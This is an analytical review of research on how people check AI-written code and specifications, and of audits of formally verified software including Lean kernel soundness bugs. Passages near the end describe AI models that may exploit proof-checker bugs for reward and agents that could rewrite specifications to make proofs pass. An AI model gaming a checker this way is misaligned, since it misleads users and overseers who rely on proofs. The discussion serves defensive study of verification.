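AI assistance can either improve or harm people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The same paper reports a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without help, with an effect size of about −0.42. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

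These results fit Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who asked for explanations kept their understanding, but the results for the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain their projects do not. This may be because a developer who asks how an operation works is about to use the answer in her own code, while a student who asks about a finished project can read the explanation and move on. Participants in all of these experiments chose what to ask. To find out whether explanations cause better understanding, researchers would have to assign some people to receive explanations and others solutions.

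An unaided test of what someone has learned also differs from a test of whether she understands a particular program. The explanations in these trials mostly covered ideas found in many textbooks, which an AI model is likely to get right. It is harder to explain correctly why one company's billing code skips certain accounts.

### Reading and writing temporal logic

Engineers often write specifications for controllers and robots in linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always" means that a condition holds at every moment from now on, "eventually" means that it holds at some moment, and "next" means that it holds at the following moment. "A until B" means that A holds up to the moment when B does, and that B eventually holds.

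Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing linear temporal logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed. The researchers first collected errors from 90 students on a university logic course, then used them to design questions for 57 students the following year, 29 researchers who had encountered the logic before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

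Participants made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. When they translated formulas into English, the two later student groups got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers got 15% wrong. When they translated English into formulas, both student groups got 47% wrong and the researchers 28%. Greenman and colleagues point out that writing matters more, because a tool will check whatever formula it receives.

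The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". At least one person in every group made it on every question that asked for a formula. For example, a rule might require the pilot flame to be lit whenever the gas valve is open. Without "always", the formula applies only to the first moment, so a controller that starts safely and later releases unburnt gas would satisfy it. A proof checker would accept a proof that the controller satisfies the formula.

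Many people also misread "until". About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who spoke aloud thought that "A until B" allows B never to happen. An engineer who believes this might write that the valve stays shut until the pilot is lit, meaning to allow for days when nobody needs heating, but her formula would require the pilot to light eventually. This mistake is less dangerous than a missing "always" because it makes the specification too strict. The proof would fail for a safe controller, and she would have to find out why. A specification that is too weak makes the proof easier, so nothing draws attention to the error.

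Better notation can remove some of the difficulty. One of the languages the students used had the keyword "after" to mean the next moment, which some of them misunderstood. The researchers renamed it "next_state" for the last group, and their data suggest that this helped. The participants also lacked a tool that many engineers have, which shows example behaviours a formula allows or forbids. They might have made fewer errors with one. However, the formulas were only a few symbols long and described three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and real specifications are longer and harder to picture.

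### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A person can translate a formula correctly and still fail to see that it permits a very bad outcome. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can see what a specification permits. It had 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. They saw a robot on a grid in a game of capture the flag, together with a specification in signal temporal logic, a variant of temporal logic that can also refer to measured quantities and exact times. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game, some plan that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. Each person judged 30 cases.

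Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have been right about half the time. Participants did better than chance on the valid specifications. They were wrong more often than right on the specifications that allowed the robot's team to lose, which are the ones a human check is supposed to catch, and the effect was large (Cohen's d = −1.12).

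Siu and colleagues showed the specifications as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. The researchers suggest that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan, though the question was about all possible plans. That would explain the errors on unsafe specifications, most of which presumably allowed some winning plans as well as losing ones.

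It would also explain why the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study could read 85% of formulas correctly, while most participants in Siu and colleagues' study could not judge a specification. Reading a formula requires working out what it says, but judging it requires searching through what may be thousands of behaviours for one that it permits and nobody wants.

Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 people who had it were highly confident and no less so when they were wrong, so a colleague could not have used their confidence to decide which judgements to recheck. People without it were slightly less confident when they were wrong. The group of experts was small and more used to writing specifications than auditing them. Nobody had practised this particular task, and Siu and colleagues do not claim that the same accuracy would hold for real robots.

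Their criticism of other researchers is better supported. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that presented temporal-logic specifications as something people could interpret, and found 25. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. At least in this part of the field, nobody had checked the assumption that people can keep control by reading specifications.

### Confirming intent through tests

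Siu and colleagues recommend showing people concrete examples alongside a specification. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar idea for code, in a method called TiCoder. A person describes a function in ordinary English, and an AI model generates several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. The person is shown a test and says whether it matches what she wants, and TiCoder discards the programs that are inconsistent with her answer.

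To ask as few questions as possible, the tool chooses tests that divide the candidates evenly. It counts how many candidates pass each test and how many fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller number by the larger. If three candidates pass and three fail, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If all six pass, the score is 0, and the answer removes none unless the person rejects the test.

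The researchers tried this with 15 people, a mixture of Microsoft staff and PhD students. For each of three small problems, a participant saw five programs, at most one of which was correct, and had to say which one, if any, did what the description asked. Each participant solved one problem with each version of the assistant:

| Assistant | Correct answers | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
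| Shows all five programs | 40% | 45 |
| First asks whether two tests are right or wrong | 84% | 28 |
| First asks the person to supply the output of two tests | 64% | 30 |

Both versions that asked about tests significantly reduced the mental load participants reported, but only one significantly increased correct answers, from 40% to 84%. Part of that increase came from having fewer programs left to choose from, but this would have raised the chance of a correct blind guess only from one in five to one in three or four. Participants were not significantly slower, even counting the time they spent on the tests. The tool clearly made people better at judging AI-written code by asking them about its behaviour, which they could judge without reading the program.

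The evidence is still thin. *Intent Formalization* (2026) treats TiCoder as a low-effort first step towards a full specification. It describes the participants in the TiCoder study as 15 professional developers, but most were PhD students. The researchers chose problems for which the model could produce useful tests, and ensured that the tests would eliminate at least one wrong program. A larger trial replaced people with a simulated user that always answered correctly. In that trial, the method raised the share of problems that the AI models solved with their first suggestion by about 46 percentage points within five questions.

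Real users do not always answer correctly, and a single wrong answer can rule out every correct program. One problem asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. The assistant asked some people to confirm this answer, and all of them did. It asked others to supply the answer themselves, and half said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that some people might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

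The tool can also miss a misunderstanding that all the candidate programs share. Any test on which the programs agree scores 0, so the tool has no basis for asking about it. For example, if an AI model writes six versions of the bank transfer and none of them checks who is making the request, no test can distinguish them on that point. The tests help a person choose between the interpretations in the candidate programs, but she still has to think of any others herself.

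### Agreeing with the tool

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough. It can go unnoticed when the proposed answer is correct. In the example with the list of numbers, everyone who confirmed the answer 0 was right, but half of the people who had to work out the answer got it wrong, so some of those who confirmed it had probably not worked it out. A record of correct approvals is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer would catch a mistake.

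People do reject proposed tests that are obviously wrong. Another problem called for a function that recognises two groups of lowercase letters joined by an underscore, and TiCoder generated a test that treated "Hello_world" as a match. Everyone who was asked to confirm this test noticed the capital letter and rejected it. The fault was visible in the test itself, whereas noticing the fault in the list problem required remembering that counting began at 0.

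Siu and colleagues found the same tendency to approve when they reanalysed data from an experiment by Greenman and colleagues that involved no AI proposals. Participants had to say whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula, and they had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. Psychologists have long known that people take longer to process negative statements than positive ones. Part of the problem may therefore be that saying yes is easier than finding a reason to say no, whether the proposal comes from a person or an AI system.

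Participants still approved most of the unsafe specifications even though Siu and colleagues paid them 67 cents for each correct answer and offered another $25 for the best results. But they faced no penalty for approving a specification that would have wrecked a robot, and the researchers suggest testing whether the prospect of a loss would make people more careful. The experiment cannot show how an engineer would behave if she were responsible for the approval.

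People are probably more tempted to approve what they review at work than in these experiments. Fakhoury and colleagues' participants knew that they were looking for faults, and at least four of the five programs they saw were wrong. Someone reviewing a good coding agent's work sees many more changes than that, and most are correct. She has reason to expect the next one to be correct, so she has to notice faults that she is not expecting. Siu and colleagues also note that their participants did not know how often specifications were valid, while people who know a real system would have formed an expectation.

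### Experts on systems they know

None of these experiments tested people on a system they had maintained for years. An engineer with that experience knows why an odd-looking check is there, which customer depends on it and what happened the last time somebody removed it. She can use that knowledge to judge a proposed change even if an agent wrote all of it. A student who first saw his program an hour ago lacks that knowledge, so the student results may exaggerate how much an expert loses by using an agent.

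Some evidence suggests that long experience helps people understand specifications and code. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifications. Years of work with formal methods best predicted how accurately they interpreted specifications. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who knew more about web programming understood their code better whichever tool they used. When they used the agent, however, their programs were no better than the novices', so a manager could not have told from the finished games who understood the code.

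The short sessions could also understate the loss. An expert's knowledge of a system becomes less accurate each time an agent changes something that she only skims, and an hour-long experiment cannot detect this. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less participation. The size of the program also matters. A person can read all 125 lines of a game's logic, but nobody can recover an understanding of a large company's software by reading it.

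To measure this, researchers would have to follow engineers for months on their own systems, randomly assign who uses agents for which work, and test what they can still explain and repair. Balepur and colleagues suggest a similar approach, quizzing programmers on their own code after every few projects. For experts, the quiz should focus on what the program would do if something changed or failed, because remembering which of two equivalent loops it contains is of little use to someone responsible for the program.

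## Audits of formally verified software

People who verify real software can spend years on one program, unlike the participants in these experiments. Auditors have examined some of these verified programs by reading and testing the code and rerunning the proofs. They found faults in specifications, in code that the proofs did not cover and in the trusted base. They also found proofs that were unfinished, had not been checked by machine, or established nothing.

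### seL4

An operating system kernel has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart, so a fault in it can undermine everything that runs on top. Klein and colleagues (2009) reported the first complete correctness proof for a general-purpose kernel in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*. Their specification defines the result of each request a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel should produce it. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, they proved that the specification allows everything the kernel's C code can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, overruns a buffer or follows a null pointer.

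The original proof of the kernel's correctness relied on the assumption that the C compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Researchers later made the assumption about the compiler unnecessary for one family of processors by proving that the compiled kernel matches the C code.

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years, and the proof took about 20, of which nine went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. At 220 working days a year, each line of C took less than half an hour to design and write and about half a day to verify. The proof exposed well over a hundred faults in C code that people had already tested. Adding one feature changed less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a sixth of the original effort. De Millo and colleagues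 had expected this kind of difficulty when they doubted that proofs could keep up with changing software.

### Two earlier audits

Yang and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers by compiling randomly generated programs with several of them and comparing the results. If two results differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two most widely used open-source compilers.

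"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports tests of several compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program. The tests found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, mainly the front end, which reads the source text. After about six years of processor time, they had found none in the verified optimisation stages, where the same tests found many in unverified compilers. This is some of the best evidence that proof removes faults, although CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, which may explain part of the difference.

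Six years later, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. These systems keep data consistent across several computers even when messages arrive late or machines fail. The study found 16 faults. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects each system to the operating system, the network and the disk, which is consistent with Fetzer's argument that proofs are about models. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. None were in the verified protocols, but some could crash a server or lose data.

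### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryptography suits formal verification because published standards define exactly what each algorithm must compute, and a small mistake can expose secrets without any visible symptom. Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, maintains the libcrux library. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* objected to Cryspen's claims that libcrux "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance," and reported several vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries.

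The most serious flaw was in hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to someone's public key. Each message needs a number that never repeats under the same key. The library took this number from a 32-bit counter, which returned to zero without raising an error after about four billion messages. An attacker could then read or forge messages, though few sessions would be that long. Other flaws included a missing check that let an attacker force a shared secret to zero, wrong output on some processors, and a crash triggered by malformed messages.

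A week later, Cryspen's chief scientist replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that developers must test and review everything else. He was revising the company's documentation to make this clearer. He accepted responsibility for one of the faults, in a code path that his test machines never ran, and wrote that another was in an unverified wrapper. But he maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code."

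His account of HACL*, an older library that Cryspen still uses, supports his view of where faults occur. HACL*'s tools generate about 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add 1,800 lines of unverified helper code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the helper code, which is about 1% of the total.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) criticised him for passing over the hpke-rs faults and reported three more. All three concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Two were errors in the formal specification, and one of those two can be checked by hand.

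ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them. To expand a number, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ, and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same result by adding half the divisor, 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing. Cryspen's specification instead added 1,664, which the author had apparently copied from the shortening step, where it is correct because that step divides by 3,329.

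| d | y | Result under the specification | Result under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,664 / 2 = 832 | 1 / 2, rounded down to 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4,993 / 16, rounded down to 312 | 3,337 / 16, rounded down to 208 |
| 11 | 0 | 1,664 / 2,048, rounded down to 0 | 1,024 / 2,048, rounded down to 0 |

Symbolic Software claims that the two disagree on every input for the values of d in use, but the last row shows a case where they agree. The specification is still clearly wrong, and anyone who had run it on zero with d = 1 would have noticed.

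The other specification error was a missing conversion. ML-KEM stores lists of numbers in two forms, much as a sound can be stored as a waveform or as a set of frequencies, and the specification added a list in one form to lists in the other. The programmer's English comment and code were both correct, but the formal statement beside them was wrong.

Symbolic Software agrees that the running code was correct in both cases. Any attempt to prove that the code met these specifications should therefore have failed, but the build settings made the verification tool accept the relevant module without proof.

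The third fault is a clearer example of the same problem. A lemma, an intermediate statement in a proof, stated that a set of 12-bit numbers all fitted in one bit, although they range from 0 to 4,095. By default, the build system skipped the proofs of slow modules, including the module containing this lemma. According to Symbolic Software, no automated job in the repository ever turned those proofs on. Cryspen's status table still listed "yes" for the module's correctness, although a comment in the module's file gave it a weaker status.

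Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs’ libcrux* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs," later reported two violations of the digital signature standard ML-DSA in running code and another wrong specification. By April, the company's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counted sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. The company's broader criticism appears in two papers by Nadim Kobeissi. *Verification Theatre* (2026) describes the problem as false assurance. *Verification Facade* (2026) more usefully defines it as real verification that "covers less than it appears to cover."

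Bhargavan was right that the serious vulnerabilities were outside the verified modules. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly favours Kobeissi, places nine of the thirteen faults from his first paper in unverified code and four inside the verified boundary. Those four appear to be the three ML-KEM faults and the wrong ML-DSA specification. Judging by the published descriptions, none of them made the running code compute a wrong answer.

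Bhargavan's statement about the verified code was misleading, because some of that code had no checked proof. He also wrote that every proposed change "must reverify all the code" before it is merged, which is false if the build skips slow modules. This is the strongest part of Kobeissi's case, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives, because the settings and the status table are in a public repository.

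Symbolic Software goes too far in calling the gap between claim and delivery "a choice". The wrong constants look like copying mistakes, and skipping slow proofs is an understandable way to keep builds quick. Both companies also sell security services, so each has a commercial interest in the outcome. They also disagree about who behaved badly over the disclosure, though that has no bearing on whether the proofs were complete. Symbolic Software alleges that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged them under its chief executive's name. Cryspen's *Security Policy* warns that the company will close proposals that do not follow its reporting rules.

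### What SP1's developers announced and what they had proved

In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced that it and another firm, Nethermind, had verified "the entire core" of SP1 Hypercube. SP1 runs a program and produces a short cryptographic certificate that it ran correctly, so that others can check the result without rerunning the program. For each kind of instruction, SP1 has a set of equations that the numbers recorded for a step must satisfy. The proofs, written in Lean, were meant to show that any step satisfying these equations does what the official description of RISC-V, an open processor design, requires.

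Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, compared the announcement with the proofs for the Ethereum Foundation. Of the 62 instructions announced, 51 had complete and correct proofs:

| Instructions | Announced | Proved | What was wrong with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Control flow | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded the inputs that fail |
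| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them for the wrong specification, and one instruction had no theorem |

The theorem with contradictory assumptions required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the kernel accepted the proof, although the proof established nothing about SP1. A copying error caused this too. The instruction was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone fixed the mistake. The four wrong specifications described instructions that load two or four bytes from memory as loading only one.

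SP1 had a bug in its implementation of the control-flow instruction JALR. JALR adds two numbers to get the address of the next instruction, and the RISC-V standard then requires it to clear the lowest bit. If the sum is 1,001, for example, the program should continue at 1,000. SP1 left out this step and failed because 1,001 is not divisible by four. The theorem assumed that the sum was divisible by four, so it did not cover any of the failing inputs. Running the standard RISC-V test suite revealed the bug.

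The bug made SP1 crash rather than issue a false certificate. An attacker might have used it to stop a service, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. The bug was outside the Lean project's declared scope, which did not include proving that SP1 could produce a certificate for every correct run. A reader of the announcement could easily have missed this limit, although the announcement listed several other assumptions. One was that SP1 correctly links separate steps into a whole program, which is a large part of what a user cares about.

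Nethermind proved 40 of the 41 arithmetic instructions it was responsible for, and Succinct proved 11 of the other 21. The two groups of instructions differ in difficulty, so these results don't show that an outside firm does better work, but they are a reason to ask who wrote each proof.

After the JALR discovery, Alex Hicks had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether they made sense for RISC-V. This exposed the contradiction and the wrong specifications. Gunton thinks manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed these problems. An AI reviewer is useful here even if it is sometimes wrong, because a person can confirm each problem it reports, but the absence of a report is much weaker evidence that no problem exists.

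### Faults beneath the verified code

A program can also have faults that come from software its proof assumes is correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. This theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged.

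A Claude agent attacked the code, with the theorems and documentation removed so that they would not bias it. It ran the code more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which the agents had not verified. That part used a size written in the file without checking it, and ran out of memory if the size was absurdly large.

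The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. When the runtime reserves memory, it adds a small fixed amount to the size requested. If the request is close to the largest number the machine can hold, the sum wraps round to a tiny number, and the program then writes far more data than fits in the memory reserved. The fault affected every version of Lean at the time, and a small archive file could trigger it.

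The tests looked for crashes and memory errors, so they provide little evidence about whether lean-zip always produces the right output. They are strong evidence about memory safety, since this kind of library has a long history of memory faults.

Some verification tools rely on solvers, large programs that automatically decide whether logical formulas can be true. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in one such solver could invalidate proofs about zero-knowledge programs, including SP1-like systems. If a tool accepts the solver's answer without a proof that a small kernel can check, the whole solver is part of the trusted base.

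### Faults in proof checkers

A soundness bug in a proof checker lets it accept a proof of something false. As with the contradictory theorem in SP1, one false statement is enough to prove any other. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In 2026, AI models made these bugs easier to find in Lean.

On 22 July, Lean (2026) fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, a malicious author would have to include a metaprogram, which is code that runs while Lean processes a file. Metaprograms help authors write proofs, but they run in the same process as the kernel, so a malicious one can interfere with it. For proofs from untrusted authors, Lean therefore recommends Comparator, a tool that processes the proof in isolation, exports the result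 as plain data, and compares it with a statement that the user trusts. Hulin's bug did not affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem in mathematics, that he had produced with AI assistance. The Lean kernel accepted it and listed no extra assumptions, and so did nanoda, a separate checker. Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a missing check in the kernel on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Lean (2026) confirmed that this bug could get past Comparator.

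In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) concluded that rechecking a proof with an independent program had not been enough. He also warned that anyone who had used Lean for the highest level of one international security certification, which requires formal proof, would need to recheck their proofs.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives a more reassuring explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The disproof had exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Chris Bailey had written nanoda separately in another language, and it made the check that the kernel missed but failed to make a different one. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so nanoda's latest version at the time would have rejected the disproof.

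The extra checker helped, but its protection was limited. Independent programs rarely make the same mistake by accident, but an AI system can look for a flaw in each and build one proof that exploits both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that his model had seen the report about nanoda. Once a flaw is public, an old version of a checker gives little protection against a dishonest author.

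Some checkers also share code or design. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean, which was derived from the official kernel, is "not really an independent implementation," and it shared the Collatz bug. In February, Breitner (2026) listed five checkers in the arena, a site that runs them all on the same tests. It now has more than thirty entries, but several are variants of one another. The number of checkers therefore overstates how many independent checks a user can get.

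The August release of Lean (2026) fixed more soundness bugs, including another that could get past Comparator unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. De Moura expects more such bugs, and Brossard quotes him as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

A user can sometimes see that a proof is risky without finding the bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) described a few lines that seemed to prove the theorem, for which Anthropic's formal proof takes 13 million lines. In an unusual case, Lean's definition of a text operation and the compiled code gave different answers, which together produced a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Someone writing a proof can choose to rely on compiled code, which is faster but requires trusting the compiler. Lean lists that choice among the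 proof's assumptions, where a careful reader could see it.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and survive at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers. Max expects that one will, because AI developers train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and such training has often taught models to cheat. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up when a model was exploiting them for reward.

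Thomas expects more soundness bugs too, but thinks people will catch the cheating. Exploits tend to be fragile, and Lean gives experts many ways to inspect a suspicious definition. For example, Lean rejects the faulty definition from the Collatz proof if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. He worries most about volume, because a small trick could be hard to find in 100 million lines.

Thomas's argument is convincing for a famous conjecture, whose proof experts would examine closely, but less so for software, where few people would study a proof that a routine update preserves an expected property. None of these accounts describes a proof written in good faith that turned out to be false, so the danger comes mainly from authors, human or AI, who gain from making the checker accept a false proof.

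### What a published guarantee must state

The audits can be compared by the location of the faults:

| Software | Specification | Unverified code around it | Trusted base | Proof missing, unfinished or unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 3 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Cryspen's libraries, first paper | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| SP1 (instructions) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

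The five SP1 instructions in the first column include JALR because its theorem excluded the failing inputs. Each Cryspen fault is counted under its main cause, although unchecked proofs also hid the wrong specifications. The rows cannot be compared as rates because the auditors used different methods and counted different things.

Proof was very effective against the faults it addressed. The auditors found no running code that violated a correct specification when the proof was fully machine-checked and its assumptions held. Memory errors and mistakes in intricate algorithms, which are common in unverified compilers and cryptography, were absent from the verified parts. Most of the remaining faults were in places users could have checked if the developers had told them what the proof did not cover.

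Some developers now mark the boundary between verified and unverified code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes proofs about SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library. SymCrypt's developers labelled each verified part in the source code, listed the status of each algorithm, and stated that the proof did not cover the interface to C. Users can then focus their testing on that interface, where the audits of HACL* and the distributed systems suggest faults are most likely.

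A guarantee must also state the property in words the user can judge and list the inputs and situations it excludes. "Verified JALR" would have misled a user, while "JALR is correct when the two numbers add up to a multiple of four" would have led someone who knew the standard to ask about the other cases. Gunton recommends a few theorems about the whole system instead of many small ones that readers must combine themselves. He also wants developers to name the exact versions of the code and the standard, and to rebuild the proofs whenever relevant code changes. Succinct had not recorded which version of SP1 its proofs described.

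Users need a way to rerun every proof in every module and a list of everything the proofs rely on. Otherwise they have to trust a status table, and Cryspen's contained "yes" for a proof that the build never checked. If a proof's author might be dishonest, or is an AI system trained to satisfy the checker, users should also run at least two current checkers that do not share code.

Finally, they need to hear about faults in time to act. Cryspen's policy did not promise public advisories for bug-fix releases until February 2026, and flyingpenguin quotes Bhargavan as admitting that "we did not do great with these advisories." When Brossard wrote about the Lean bug in August, it had no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue that many organisations monitor. It now has one, NVD's *CVE-2026-72844 Detail*, so a company that depends on Lean proofs can learn from its ordinary security alerts that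 the proofs need rechecking.

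## Trials of AI systems that analyse code and write proofs

Proof removed whole classes of faults from the audited software, but few teams could afford it. The seL4 team spent about half a day verifying each line of C. If AI systems can write proofs cheaply, people are left with the work that machines cannot do or should not do alone. Trials published between December 2025 and December 2026 suggest that AI has already taken over much of the proof writing, but they provide less evidence about who will decide what to prove.

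### From short exercises to operating systems

When Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was new, a researcher at the formal methods company Galois tried it on the kind of proof that people write in Lean or Rocq. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent completed many complex steps by itself but still needed an expert as its "project manager".

Early benchmarks used very short programs. One AI system proved 90% of 150 Rust programs that averaged 32 lines each, but a similar system completed 20% or less of the proofs from three real software projects. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collected 849 proof tasks from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. The average task had 947 lines, including 496 of specification and 50 of proof.

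The best combination of model and agent proved more than 80% of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes per task. It also proved 83% of the 157 tasks from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code was not yet public, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The models also proved 33 other Atmosphere tasks that the human experts had not finished. Two Claude models did better with an ordinary coding agent and a short prompt than with a system that guided them through each stage.

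Most of that prompt consists of prohibitions. The agent must not change the program, its preconditions or its postconditions, and must not assume what it is supposed to prove. It must also run a separate program that checks for this kind of cheating. Without these rules, an agent could rewrite the specification until the proof succeeded.

The tasks also left out much of the work. Experts had already divided each system into functions, written every specification, and stated the lemmas from elsewhere in the project that each original proof used. The agent could see those lemma statements. The trial therefore shows that AI can often prove a well-chosen statement when the supporting lemmas are available, but it does not show that AI can choose the statements.

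Other work from early 2026 gives a better idea of how much work was left for people. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe how their company, Runtime Verification, used two commercial AI provers on cryptographic code. One prover, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that decides how far to shrink a problem in each round of a protocol. The theorems set upper limits on the function's output, so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy both.

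The AI provers handled routine lemmas well, but people still had to design the specifications, find the loop invariants and choose the mathematical abstractions. This evidence comes from only two theorems and some informal experiments. Klaus and colleagues expected the division of work to change, and finding loop invariants soon stopped being a human task.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported the largest trial so far, which Anthropic ran with the formal methods company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software.

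Those libraries already had fuzz tests. Each test passes generated data to one entry point, where outside programs can call the library, and checks whether the library crashes. Claude turned the tests into specifications that cover every input instead of only the inputs tried. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs cover all inputs of up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

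RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude proved 239 entry points free of crashes under stated conditions, and that Rocq checked the proofs. The proofs cover the compiled RISC-V instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But most laptops and phones use other processors, and the proofs do not directly cover the versions those devices run.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the same figure. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. At that ratio, no company could have paid people to write the proofs. The work now takes computing power instead of expert time, but it isn't free. Anthropic used about six billion output tokens (words or parts of words that a model generates) to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

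While trying to prove that programs never crash, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, because such a proof cannot succeed if some input causes a crash. One bug, in an image decoder, took about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory to trigger, a combination that a fuzzer would rarely try. In another, a counter could fall below zero during decompression and make the program write outside its memory. Claude also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that let a user bypass a restriction on loading files.

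Claude then repaired the faults and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. De Millo and colleagues had doubted that proofs could keep up with changing software, and this is good evidence that they can for a simple property.

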